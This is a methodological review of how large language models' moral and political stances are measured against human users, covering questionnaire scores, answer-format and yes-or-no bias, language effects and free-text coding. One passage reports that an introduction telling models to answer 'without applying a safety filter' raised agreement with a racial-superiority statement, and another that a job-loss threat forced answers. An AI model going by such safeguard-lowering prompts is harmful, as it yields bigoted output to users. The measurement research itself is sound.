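*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared 21 models with a representative sample of Americans on 116 vignettes. On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity (another name for purity) less harshly. The largest gap was on loyalty. Kirgis suggests this is because loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly. At most companies, the more capable models were further from the human averages. If that trend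 has continued, users of the most capable models have further to drift, which would make any drift easier to detect. But the human sample is from a 2015 study, so some of the gap could be due to changes in American opinion since then.

Coppolillo and Ferrara (2026) report a different result for loyalty in *MOSAIC*. They gave the MFQ-2 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B, five times each, and all three scored high on loyalty as well as on care and proportionality. Kirgis's sample also included Gemini 2.0 Flash and two other Llama 3 models, so the choice of instrument probably explains part of the difference. Someone can endorse loyalty in the abstract and still think that a joke about the company's bad year does little harm.

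By contrast, the earliest results, from Abdulhai and colleagues, put the default scores of GPT-3 and PaLM mostly closest to those of conservatives. Later training may have changed the models' positions, but part of the difference could also come from the early models giving similar ratings to every question. Conservatives weight the five foundations fairly evenly, so a model that answers this way will resemble them whether or not it has processed the questions.

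*STONIC* (2026) reports centred questionnaire scores on Schwartz's values for 14 openly available models. Self-direction (+0.84), universalism (+0.81) and benevolence (+0.70) scored highest, and power (−1.64) scored by far the lowest, with conformity and tradition both at −0.64. This mostly fits Schwartz's circle, where the three top values are next to one another, power is opposite universalism, and tradition and conformity are opposite self-direction. However, the scores do not rise and fall smoothly around the circle, because stimulation (−0.15) is lower than both of its neighbours, self-direction and hedonism (+0.25).

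Most of the 12 models that Yuan and colleagues tested started out economically left and socially libertarian on the Political Compass Test. Faulborn and colleagues wanted to know how much of this lean came from the test. They collected 89 statements from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey, and labelled each as left or right and as economic or cultural. They put every statement to 11 models in 30 versions, three times each, which gave 88,110 answers. In nine of the ten ways of asking, the models answered in free text, and a separate model classified each answer as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated.

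Faulborn and colleagues take the share of answers that agree with left-wing statements minus the share that disagree, and do the same for right-wing statements. They then subtract the left result from the right one and divide by two, so the score runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Suppose a model agrees with 60% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, and agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%. The two results are 0.4 and −0.2, so the score is (−0.2 − 0.4)/2 = −0.3. A model that agreed with everything would score 0. To detect such models, they had GPT-4 write a version of each statement from the opposite political side.

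Models with only pretraining scored around zero. Instruction-tuned models scored further left, though even the most left-leaning were only about halfway to the end of the scale. GPT-4 was close to the centre. GPT-3.5 was clearly on the left, and looked more left-wing on the Political Compass Test than on the World Values Survey statements. The Political Compass Test also exaggerated the cultural lean of several smaller models. Wording could even reverse a model's apparent view of welfare. GPT-3.5 agreed with the Political Compass Test statement that people who refuse work should not expect society's support, but also with the World Values Survey statement that the government should do more to provide for everyone.

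This is good evidence that the Political Compass Test overstates the lean of some models. The exact sizes are less certain, because Faulborn and colleagues discarded the third of the answers that their classifier was least sure about. If hedged answers were harder to classify, discarding them would make the models look more opinionated than they were. The models are also old. GPT-5.2, the newest commercial model in Yuan and colleagues' study, came out a year ago, and ChatGPT now runs on GPT-6.

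### Do the scores form a profile?

A model's average questionnaire answers can look like a moral outlook without being one. Libovický tested this with 143 questions from the World Values Survey and four openly available models with seven to nine billion parameters: Llama 3, Mistral, EuroLLM and Qwen 2.5. The models answered in English, German and Czech. Some prompts asked for only a number, and others for step-by-step reasoning first. Libovický also compared sampling at a temperature of 0.7 with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

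One measure of agreement was the mean squared difference. Libovický rescaled the answers to between 0 and 1, squared the gap between the model's average and a country's average on each question, and averaged the squares over the questions. The United States and the United Kingdom differ by 0.009 on this measure, and Germany and Iran by 0.069. Mistral with reasoning and sampling differed from Americans by 0.022, about as much as some Western countries differ from one another. With reasoning and greedy decoding, it differed by 0.188, almost three times the difference between Germany and Iran.

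Prompting and decoding choices can raise or lower a model's apparent agreement with a population. Libovický found that asking for reasoning first brought Mistral closer to Americans when its answers were sampled (from 0.041 to 0.022) but moved it further away under greedy decoding (from 0.094 to 0.188). Greedy decoding is probably also at a disadvantage because it gives a single whole number for each question, while population averages usually fall between whole numbers, as the average of many samples can. Libovický found that the mean squared difference took about 100 samples to settle, whereas most earlier studies had used between one and ten.

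A model could closely match a population's average on every question without its answers being correlated the way people's are. Suppose that people who think religion is important tend to reject assisted dying. A model could match both averages even if its answers to the two questions were unrelated. It could also match them by answering like a devout believer in half its runs and a committed secularist in the rest, which would make the two answers far more strongly correlated than they are in people.

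Libovický's self-correlation distance measures this difference in structure:

- For each pair of questions, compute the correlation between the two answers across human respondents, and put all the correlations in a table.
- Make a second table for the model, using separate runs of the questionnaire in place of separate people.
- Subtract one table from the other, square the differences, add them up and take the square root.

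With three questions, the human correlations might be −0.5, −0.4 and 0.3, and the model's −0.9, −0.9 and 0.9. The absolute differences are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and their squares add up to 0.77. Each pair of questions appears twice in the full correlation table, so the sum doubles to 1.54, and the distance is its square root, about 1.24. Libovický's published distances are too small to be plain sums over 143 questions, so they must include some rescaling and are mainly useful for comparison with one another.

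Self-correlation distances between pairs of countries were 0.64 to 0.95. The models' distances from people were about 1.1 to 2.1, so every model was further from people than any two of the countries were from each other. In the setting where Mistral matched the averages best (0.022), its self-correlation distance was 1.62, worse than Llama 3's 1.29, even though Llama 3 matched the averages less well. In several settings the models' answers were too strongly correlated with each other, especially on national pride and cultural identity.

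I think this result is a good reason to be careful with averages, but it undermines the idea of a model profile less than it first appears to. Libovický ran the whole questionnaire in one conversation, so each model could see its earlier answers and may have stayed consistent with them. A model also isn't a population, and one person who took the survey a hundred times would not show the correlations that exist between different people either.

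A fairer comparison would be between many models and many people. Kirgis did something like this with the 21 models and found that scores for loyalty, authority and sanctity were correlated across models, as they are across people. The correlation between care and fairness was much weaker. Coppolillo and Ferrara report more alarming results, such as a negative correlation between two scales that both measure support for equality. But they tested only three models, and each gave almost the same answers every time, so their correlations mostly reflect how those three models happen to differ.

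An authority score summarizes a model's answers to six questions. Treating it as the weight the model gives to authority in general assumes that it would predict the answer to a seventh question about authority. That assumption is shaky even for people. In the Norwegian sample, Cronbach's alpha, which is near 1 when the answers within a scale are strongly correlated, was only 0.62 to 0.72 for the five foundations. A drift test can avoid the assumption by comparing the model and the users question by question and using the foundation scores only as a summary.

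### Putting the model and its users on one scale

The main advantage of a questionnaire for a drift test is that users can take it too, so the gap between them and the model can be found by subtracting their scores. If the Norwegians in the example started using Gemma 4, they would begin about six points below it on both care and fairness, and drift toward the model should raise both scores. Their average loyalty score already matches the model's, so it would be almost useless for detecting drift.

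Comparing a model with its users only works if both answer the same questions. Libovický dropped the survey's questions about income, health and personal experience, and changed "your life" to "human life" so that the models would be less likely to refuse. Researchers who make changes like these need to give users the changed version too, and can't rely on published averages for the original. Rewording can't easily fix the PVQ, which asks how much a described person "is like you". A user can answer that from experience, but it's unclear what a chatbot's answer refers to.

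People and models may also use a rating scale differently, with one side avoiding the extremes. Centring the ratings removes differences in average but not in spread. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, avoided both differences by having 35 people and 12 models sort the same 140 moral statements by priority into nine columns, from −4 to +4. Eight statements had to go in each end column and 28 in the middle one, so every respondent had the same average and spread. They found that a model could match people well overall but poorly on particular groups of values. The disadvantage for a drift test is that users can't raise one statement without lowering another, so a change of mind about a single issue also changes where they place other statements. Sorting 140 statements before and after a conversation is also demanding for participants.

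General questionnaires may miss changes on specific issues. An hour of discussion about assisted dying might move someone's view of the law by a full point without changing how much weight they give to purity. Researchers should therefore add questions on the topics that users will actually discuss, and ask the model the same questions. They also need the model's absolute position on each question, which is harder to measure reliably than its rank among other models. When Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models a set of two-option scenarios, the models kept roughly the same order across topics, roles, languages and temperatures, but their scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale.

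## How wording, answer format and language change the result

A model's questionnaire score depends partly on its stance and partly on how the researcher asked the questions. A drift test needs to separate the two, because people who talk to a chatbot about assisted dying never see the answer options, letter labels or rating scale used to produce the score.

### Forced choices and paraphrases

In early 2024, Röttger and colleagues reviewed the 12 studies they could find that had given a language model the Political Compass Test. Ten of them used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the test's four answers. Only three tested whether changing the prompt changed the result, and eight did not report settings such as temperature.

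Röttger and colleagues then measured how forcing a choice affected whether models picked an option. One version of GPT-3.5 did so for only one of 62 propositions when it was free to decline, but for 61 when the researchers told it that it had to pick one "or I will lose my job". The Llama 2 models, by contrast, complied with plain instructions but not with threats. GPT-4 gave almost no usable answers under any instruction.

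Small changes in wording also shifted the scores. Röttger and colleagues wrote ten near-identical versions of the line that introduces each proposition, for example by replacing "opinion" with "view". GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis when asked how it "perceives" the propositions, but −3.2 and −4.4 when told to "state" its opinion. Mistral moved about as far, from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5). Both shifts are larger than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020, according to the test's website.

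All four positions are in the left-libertarian quarter of the map, so the wording would not matter to a researcher who only wanted to know the quarter. But a drift test needs the model's answer to each proposition, and GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62. It agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". If users came to disagree with that proposition, a researcher could not tell whether they had moved toward the model.

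These results probably overstate how unstable the model's opinions were. Röttger and colleagues illustrated the problem with phrasings whose scores were far apart, and two phrasings picked at random would usually give closer scores. They also ran every prompt at a temperature of zero, which can exaggerate small differences between phrasings. Suppose a model agrees with a proposition with probability 0.55 under one phrasing and 0.45 under another. At temperature 1, it gives a similar mix of answers to both phrasings, but at zero it always agrees under the first and always disagrees under the second.

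Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, describe this trade-off with the law of total variance. If *C* is the model's score and *s* is the prompt,

Var(*C*) = E[Var(*C* | *s*)] + Var(E[*C* | *s*]).

The first term on the right is the average variance among repeated answers to one prompt, and the second is the variance between the prompts' averages. If agreement counts as 1 and disagreement as 0, the total in the example is 0.25 at either temperature. At temperature 1, repeated answers account for 0.2475 of it and the phrasing for 0.0025. At temperature 0, the phrasing accounts for all of it. Debevc and colleagues found the same pattern in the larger open models they tested: lowering the temperature left the total roughly the same but made the models more sensitive to the prompt. A researcher who sets the temperature to zero to get stable answers may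 only hide the instability.

### Option order, labels and other settings

Debevc and colleagues gave the Political Compass Test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They asked every proposition in 300 combinations of language, introductory text, instruction wording, answer key and option order, and read the probability of each answer directly from the model. They also tested three levels of quantization (storing a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory). Averaged over all these variations, the larger models still leaned left-libertarian. Language, instruction wording and answer key format all moved the scores noticeably, while quantization had the smallest effect. The small effect of quantization is useful for a drift test because companies rarely say how they quantize the models they serve.

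Debevc and colleagues calculated how the test would score a model that ignored the propositions and always picked the first option, "strongly disagree". It would score 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, which would make it look clearly authoritarian. To prevent this, they used four versions of each question: the original, one with the answers in reverse order, one with the answer keys reversed, and one with both reversed. A model that chooses only by position or key scores zero on both axes when its results are averaged over the four versions.

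The drawback is that a score near the centre could come from either a moderate model or one that ignored the questions. Debevc and colleagues checked this by measuring the share of each model's answers that pointed in the left-libertarian direction. The share was 50% for the smallest Gemma model, which is what guessing would produce, and about 70% for the largest.

Unbalanced options can also make a model appear to have moral preferences it does not have. In the Moral Machine experiment, people decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. An earlier study gave language models thousands of such scenarios and concluded that they shared several human preferences. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that the study had not balanced which outcomes appeared as "Case 1" and which as "Case 2". If Case 1 spared the younger group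 in 70% of the scenarios, a model that always answered "Case 1" would appear to favour the young. With balanced scenarios, some models' apparent preferences disappeared. Changing the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed the preferences of Llama 2 7B, an old and small model.

More recent benchmarks still have this weakness. Didenko and colleagues' value benchmark always shows its two options in the same order. Where they could tell which option expressed the value being counted, that option came second in 129 of 141 scenarios. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore score higher on that value whatever its stance. They report that a pilot study found no substantial order effects, but they no longer have the details.

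Questionnaires with rating scales have a similar problem, because some respondents agree with almost everything. To catch this, psychologists include reversed statements, such as "I am quiet" alongside "I am talkative". People who agree with one kind tend to disagree with the other. According to Didenko and colleagues, a 2026 study by Meyer, Garcia and Wulff found a correlation of about −0.7 to −0.8 between the two kinds of statement in people, but +0.6 to +0.8 across 56 language models. Models that agreed more with the statements also agreed more with their opposites. Without reversed statements, researchers could mistake this habit for a consistent set of values.

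Averaging over many prompts only helps if they all ask the same question. In one of their introductions, Debevc and colleagues told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When the models answered in chat, this introduction moved the social score toward authoritarian in all 12 model variants, by 0.6 to 3.1 points. It also raised agreement with a statement of racial superiority by an average of 1.3 steps on a four-step scale. Including such a prompt in the average would move the estimated default stance away from what a neutral user would get.

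### Language

In the study by Debevc and colleagues, a model's scores across 14 languages often had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.8 points on the 20-point axes. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the two languages furthest apart would differ by about two points. A persona such as "authoritarian right" stayed in roughly the same region of the map across languages, so the models did not seem to adopt a different political outlook in each one. Slovenian and Persian moved the scores about as much as French and German, so the shifts aren't simply due to models being worse at languages with less training text.

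In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write passages instead of answering multiple-choice questions. The passages covered 14 topics, including immigration, gender and climate change, in 16 languages. For each topic and language, each model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten in response to a neutral request. A classifier trained on the passages for and against then placed each of the other ten between the two sides. The average of those ten placements is the "neutral point".

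Amayuelas and colleagues then broke down the variation in the neutral point that followed a pattern across languages, topics and models. Effects involving language accounted for 62% of this systematic variance, topic for 26% and effects involving the model for 12%. By this measure, the language a person writes in matters about five times as much as which of the 11 models they use.

Most of the language effect depended on the topic. Differences between languages that held across all topics made up 1.0% of the total variance, compared with 6.4% for differences that varied by topic. The gap between two languages could be wide on democracy but narrow or reversed on another issue. A researcher therefore can't measure a model's stance in English and apply a fixed correction to get its stance in Greek.

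The language pattern was similar across models. Each model's pattern was compared with the average of the other ten, and the mean correlation was 0.61. The models may have learned similar associations from similar text in each language. But all 11 also received the same translated phrases, so a slightly loaded translation would have shifted all their results in the same direction. Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two explanations.

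There are other reasons not to take the five-to-one ratio too literally. A neutral passage is scored relative to what the same model wrote for and against the position in the same language, so if a model's case against immigration is milder in Greek than in English, an identical neutral passage will get a different score in each. A slant that moves the for, against and neutral passages together will not show up at all. On individual passages, the rank correlation between human raters and the classifier was only 0.31 to 0.37, compared with 0.64 between two people.

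Even so, the study is good evidence that one passage is a poor measure of a model's position. Systematic differences made up just 12% of the total variance, and the other 88% came from differences between prompts within the same model, language and topic. Some of that variation is expected, because the ten prompts differed in genre and in the aspect of the topic they asked about. A passage on the costs of a climate policy should differ from one on its benefits. But averaging ten passages only reduces the prompt variance from 88 to 8.8, which is still nearly three-quarters of the 12 that researchers want to measure. Reducing it to a tenth of the systematic variance would take about 73 passages.

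A drift test should therefore measure the model in each language that participants use, on the topics they will discuss. The translations also need checking, preferably with two independent versions of each question.

### Irrelevant details

Real users surround their questions with details that should not affect the answer. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such details do affect it by placing short stories before moral questions. The stories described mild experiences such as a pleasant picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. The researchers left out serious events such as a death in the family, which might excuse someone from ordinary duties.

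On the ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios, which include the dying mother who asks for help, adding a story changed the probability of choosing a given action by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. When models judged everyday behaviour as good, acceptable or wrong, the probability of a verdict changed by an average of 6 to 48 points. The largest changes were in Gemma 3 4B, which called behaviour wrong much more often after an unpleasant story. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce the effect, and in some models increased it.

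The averages for the ambiguous scenarios ignore direction. If a story about a picnic moves one answer up by 15 points and another down by 15, the average change is 15, although the two would cancel in a score for the whole questionnaire. In the unambiguous scenarios, unpleasant stories consistently pushed answers toward breaking moral rules, by up to 30 points compared with no story but at most 9 points compared with a neutral story. So a good part of the effect seems to come from adding any story at all, and less from the emotion.

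Some models may also have interpreted the task as predicting what a person would do, which can differ from the model's view of what the person should do. When Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, for example, it speculated that a user with an untidy roommate might be in a bad mood and considered how such a person was likely to act.

Three of the four models that Shaw and colleagues tested with stories had only three or four billion parameters, and the effects were consistently smaller for the fourth, GPT-4.1. Current chatbots may be affected even less, but this needs to be tested. A simple test is to put different ordinary details, such as a bad commute or a nice lunch, before the neutral question and measure how much the answers vary.

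### Separating the stance from the answer format

Studies so far show that answer format matters, but most don't show how much of a particular answer comes from the format. Huang (2026) designed a set of questions to measure this in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. The study tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 20 dilemmas. Most of the models ran at several reasoning settings, making 23 configurations. Huang collected 1.35 million answers, each in a fresh conversation at temperature 1. Some models refused to answer two dilemmas about vets, so the main results use the other 18.

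Each dilemma has two courses of action. One follows cost-benefit reasoning, which can mean breaking a moral rule for the greater good, and the other keeps to the rule. A positive stance score indicates a preference for the cost-benefit course, and a negative score indicates a preference for the rule.

Huang measured the stance without yes-or-no questions by having models rate how acceptable each course of action was. The question took 24 forms, which combined two scales (0 to 10 and 0 to 100), three wordings ("acceptable", "right" and "should"), both directions of the scale and both courses of action. Huang converted every rating to a number between 0 and 1, then subtracted the average for the rule-following course from the average for the cost-benefit course. A model that rates the cost-benefit course 0.7 and the rule-following course 0.4 has a stance of +0.3.

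The ratings were fairly consistent across forms. On a scale from −1 to 1, the typical spread was 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration, while each model's stances on different dilemmas covered a range of at least 1.35. The ruler also detected real disagreements between models. On the "Rwanda" dilemma, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored +0.99, and the other models averaged about −0.67. Gemini 3 Flash gave similar answers across the forms and defended the same choice in free text, so the format can't explain the difference.

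**Flip pairs.** Huang then asked the same models yes-or-no questions in flip pairs, which are two forms of one question that pose the same decision but differ in one feature of the answer format. In the main pairs, one form asks whether the model approves of the cost-benefit course of action, and the other asks whether the model opposes it.

Let *p*(+) be the probability that the model endorses the course when endorsing it takes a "yes", and *p*(−) the probability when endorsing it takes a "no". Then

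*z* = *p*(+) + *p*(−) − 1

is the stance, and

*b* = *p*(+) − *p*(−)

is the format bias. Both run from −1 to 1, and a positive *b* means a pull toward "yes".

Suppose the course of action is helping a patient to die. A model says yes 90% of the time when asked if it approves, so *p*(+) = 0.9. It says no 30% of the time when asked if it opposes, so *p*(−) = 0.3. Its stance *z* is 0.9 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.2, which is weak support, and its format bias *b* is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. On the same scale, asking only about approval would give a stance of +0.8, and asking only about opposition would give −0.4. In general, the two questions give *z* + *b* and *z* − *b*, which have opposite signs whenever the bias is larger in magnitude than the stance.

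The formulas assume that approving and opposing are complements. A person with no view might reasonably say no to both questions, and *b* would count this as bias. Forced yes-or-no answers cannot fully rule out this explanation, as Huang acknowledges, but other results suggest it isn't the main one for the largest biases.

**Words and positions.** Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off had the largest bias. When "yes" was printed first, its average *b* was −0.91, meaning it answered "no" to nearly everything, whether the question was about approval or opposition. This could be a pull toward the word "no" or toward the last option. To separate the two, Huang also printed "no" first, and the bias shrank to about −0.48. The average of the two figures, −0.70, is the pull toward the word "no", which stays the same when the order changes. Half their difference, −0.21, is the pull toward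 the last option.

If Sonnet 4.5 had said no to both questions because it was neutral, it should have done the same when letters replaced the words. Huang tested this by asking for answers such as "A" for yes or "B" for no, varying which letter meant yes and which came first. The model then showed almost no preference for the negative verdict. The scoring software could not read many of this model's answers, so the estimate for letters rests on only 11 dilemmas and the yes-or-no estimate on 43% of the planned comparisons. The exact sizes are therefore uncertain, but a bias of −0.91 is too large to dismiss.

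**A preference for the affirmative answer.** On the yes-or-no questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna with no reasoning had a bias of −0.08, which Huang could not distinguish from zero. When it answered with letters instead, it favored whichever letter meant yes by +0.42. This means it gave the affirmative answer about 71% of the time, although half the questions asked about approval and half about opposition. The preference also appeared when Huang replaced the letters with numbers, symbols or words in other languages.

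The plain yes-or-no questions did not reveal this preference, which is puzzling because "yes" is also an affirmative verdict. A pull toward the printed word "no" may have cancelled it, or the preference may arise only when the model has to translate a verdict into a label. In Huang's supplement, when the whole question was rewritten instead of replacing "approve" with "oppose", the preference shrank from +0.42 to +0.13, and to between +0.07 and +0.13 across three sets of labels. None of these smaller values could be distinguished from zero. A pull toward the word "no" also appeared, at −0.29. Luna's +0.42 therefore applies to one way of asking, and researchers shouldn't subtract it from other scores as if it were a fixed trait.

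**Close calls.** Format had the most influence on dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided. Huang describes this with the formula

*p*(±) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± *m*)/*s*)),

where θ is the stance from the graded ruler, *m* is the model's susceptibility to the format and *s* is how gradually its answers change from no to yes as the stance increases. Take a model with *m* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.3. On a dilemma where θ = 0, the two probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, so *b* is 0.46. Where θ = 0.9, they are 0.98 and 0.88, and *b* is only 0.10.

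A small average bias can therefore mean that the format has little effect on the model or that most of the questions were easy for it. A drift test relies on contested questions. If models are undecided on those too, the format will most affect the answers that the test needs to be reliable.

Letting models reason before answering reduced bias in some of them but not all. Sonnet 4.5's bias shrank from −0.91 to −0.22, and Luna's preference for affirmative verdicts fell from +0.42 with no reasoning to +0.22 with high reasoning. But GPT-5.4 mini's bias on the yes-or-no questions rose from +0.01 to +0.19 at low reasoning, then fell to +0.11 at high reasoning.

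Reasoning can also change the stance itself. On one of the assisted-suicide dilemmas, GPT-5.5's graded stance rose from +0.35 without reasoning to +0.58 at the high setting, and Luna's rose from +0.02 to +0.25. Debevc and colleagues found that turning on reasoning in Qwen 3 roughly halved the area over which its political scores varied, but also moved the average 0.33 points to the left. Reasoning can therefore make answers more consistent while also shifting the position they express. The setting's name doesn't reliably indicate whether a model reasoned, since Anthropic's Sonnet 5 did no reasoning in 99% of Huang's requests at the low setting.

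### Agreement between ratings and free-text decisions

One solution to the problems caused by answer formats is to remove them. Huang also asked 21 of the configurations to state in their own words what they would do, with no printed options. Judge models from two companies then recorded whether each reply chose the cost-benefit course, the rule-following course or neither clearly. Both judges found a clear decision in 97.5% of about 23,000 replies. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both had scored, and differed on the rest only over whether the reply made a clear commitment.

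These decisions matched the graded ratings well, with a median correlation of 0.87 across the dilemmas. The free-text decisions correlated equally well with *z*, the stance from the balanced yes-or-no questions. The dilemmas therefore ranked similarly within each model under three quite different ways of asking. This is good evidence that the models had stable stances to measure, at least on these 18 dilemmas.

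But correlation does not show that the levels match. If a model's free-text decisions favoured the cost-benefit course by an extra 0.3 on every dilemma, the correlation would stay the same, but the distance between the model and its users would change. The prompt also told the models they had to decide, whereas users asking for advice usually leave them free not to. Röttger and colleagues found that answers changed again when models could write freely about a proposition.

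### A protocol for a stable estimate

Repeating one question many times is a poor way to spend a budget. In Huang's graded ratings, chance differences between repeated answers made up only about 10% of the variance between forms in the median configuration, and 40% of repeated questions got identical answers every time. If *F* forms each get *R* answers, the variance of the overall average is

*V*(form)/*F* + *V*(repeat)/(*F* × *R*).

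Suppose the variance between forms is 0.02, which corresponds to the median spread of 0.14 that Huang found, and the variance between repeats is 0.01. Asking one form 120 times gives a standard error of 0.14. Asking 24 forms five times each also takes 120 answers but gives a standard error of 0.03. The formula treats the forms as independent, so it leaves out any bias they all share. Guarding against that bias requires balanced pairs of forms.

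The following procedure should give a stance that is stable enough to use as a reference:

1. Test the configuration that participants will use. Huang found that a developer tool could add a 17,766-character system prompt to a single question. Using such a tool was associated with an average change of 0.34 in Gemini 3 Flash's graded stance, though changes over time may explain part of that.
2. Write at least a dozen forms of each question, and have people check that they ask the same thing. Balance approval against opposition, the order of the options and the direction of the rating scale. Include some forms that let the model decline.
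3. Ask each form about five times in fresh conversations.
4. Calculate the stance, the format bias and the spread between forms separately for every question. If the bias is larger than the stance, a single form could put the model on the wrong side, so do not rely on that question unless other methods give the same answer.
5. Ask for a free-text reply to each question as well, and have two judge models from different companies classify the position. Compare the levels as well as the correlation.
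6. Repeat a fixed subset of the questions throughout the study. Between June and August 2026, one of Huang's measures of order bias in Sonnet 4.6 roughly halved, from −0.18 to −0.09, although the model's name had not changed. Another measure of format bias stayed at −0.27, so a single summary score might have missed the change.

Not all the variation that remains is error. It depends on whether users would encounter it.

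| What varies | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| Order of options, labels, direction of the scale, "approve" or "oppose" | Average it away, and publish the bias as a check on quality |
| Near-synonyms and incidental details | Average over them for the central position, and report the spread as part of the stance |
| Language, reasoning setting, system prompt, model version and date | Report a separate stance for each |

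Letter labels exist only in the survey, so researchers can't use an answer that depends on them to predict what users will read. Wording, however, varies among users, since one will ask for the model's "view" and another for its "thoughts". If the model supports assisted dying under one wording and opposes it under the other, its users receive conflicting advice. Each person usually writes in the same language. Someone who always writes in Greek gets the model's Greek answers, so researchers should compare that person's views with the model's stance in Greek, not with its average stance over 16 languages.

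## Where free-text answers part from survey answers

Someone who asks a chatbot about assisted dying gets several paragraphs of prose, perhaps with sympathy first, then arguments on both sides, then a hedged suggestion. A questionnaire profile is useful for a drift test only if it matches the views expressed in such replies. To check this, researchers have to extract a position from prose, which they do in five main ways.

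| Method | How it works | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Human coding | People label each reply as agreeing, disagreeing or neither | Coders disagree about hedged replies |
| Judge model | Another language model labels the replies, following written instructions | The judge repeats the same mistake on every similar reply, so more data doesn't help |
| Stance classifier | A smaller model learns to label replies from hand-labelled examples | It does badly on replies unlike its examples |
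| Paired prompts | The model gets matching requests from two opposing sides, and a judge compares the replies | The comparison shows whether the model treats the sides alike, but not which side it favours |
| Probability of pre-labelled replies | Researchers compute how likely the model is to write replies that are known to express certain values | The model might never write any of those replies |

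Human coders agree most often when the model has to take a side. Röttger and colleagues told two models to write texts that clearly agreed or disagreed with a proposition, and their coders differed on 5 of 200 replies. The coders differed on 18 of the 100 replies in which models had not picked an option. Faulborn and colleagues had two people label 264 answers and got a kappa of 0.68 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Chatbots tend to hedge on contested questions, so human coding is probably least reliable on the replies that matter most for a drift test.

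Judge models do well on easy cases but are less accurate on harder comparisons. When Röttger and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge, it matched the human labels on 99% of one model's replies and all of the other's. In *VAL-Bench*, Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025) checked a judge that scores pairs of replies from 0 if they contradict each other to 100 if they agree. Human annotators gave an average of 99 to pairs written to agree and 3 to pairs written to contradict each other, while the judge gave 82 and 8. With this judge, a model that never contradicted itself would appear to do so fairly often.

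Two judges can also agree and both be wrong. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time on whether a pair of replies was even-handed, compared with 85% for human raters on a similar task. But the *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

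Faulborn and colleagues first tried a ready-made stance classifier, which did poorly. They then trained it on 1,320 answers they had labelled by hand. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false labels, roughly doubled to 0.93, but only on the two-thirds of answers it was most confident about.

### From multiple choice to opinion pieces

In 2024, Röttger and colleagues compared two ways of asking GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B about the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test. In one, the models had to pick one of the listed answers. In the other, they were told to take a clear stance on the proposition in a blog post, opinion piece or similar text. Each format had ten versions.

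GPT-3.5 agreed with 19 of the propositions in most multiple-choice versions but disagreed with them in most free-text ones. Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any proposition.

Röttger and colleagues report that the switches mostly went from left to right and from authoritarian to libertarian. This is weak evidence of a change in political outlook. Every switch was from agreement to disagreement, so a shift to the right only means that the proposition was left-wing. The counts are also small. On economic propositions, 4 of GPT-3.5's 6 switches and 7 of Mistral's 10 went from left to right.

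A simpler explanation is that the models tended to agree when picking options and to disagree when writing. In the hand-coded sample of written replies, 79% disagreed with the proposition. Reversing the propositions would help separate the two explanations.

The written answers were slightly more stable. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself across the written versions on 13 propositions, compared with 23 in multiple choice, and Mistral did so on 10, compared with 14. A general tendency to disagree could also explain the lower counts, because a model that rejects nearly everything rarely contradicts itself.

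### Values in questionnaires and in everyday replies

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's questionnaire scores on Schwartz's ten values predict how it responds to everyday requests. They used eight openly available models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. Each model completed the 40-item and 21-item versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire.

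For the everyday requests, Song and colleagues used an existing dataset called Value Portrait. It contains 104 real queries, some from chatbot conversations and others from Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby. Each query has five possible replies, which makes 520 query-response pairs. Its creators had 681 people complete a values questionnaire and rate how similar the replies were to their own thinking. A reply counts as expressing benevolence, for example, if its ratings correlated at 0.30 or higher with people's benevolence scores.

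The models did not write replies for the main comparison. Song and colleagues instead computed the probability that each model would produce each of the existing ones. The score for a value *c* is

score(*c*) = (1/|*S*(*c*)|) Σₛ (1/|*R*(*c*, *s*)|) Σᵣ log *P*(*r* | *s*),

where *S*(*c*) is the set of queries with at least one reply labelled *c*, *R*(*c*, *s*) is the set of replies to query *s* with that label, and *P*(*r* | *s*) is the probability that the model answers *s* with exactly the text *r*.

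Suppose only two queries have replies labelled "benevolence". The first has two such replies, with log probabilities of −80 and −90, and the second has one, at −100. The first query averages −85, so the benevolence score is (−85 − 100)/2 = −92.5. Averaging within each query first stops a query with several labelled replies from counting more than the others. The ten scores rank the values, and this ranking can be compared with the one from a questionnaire.

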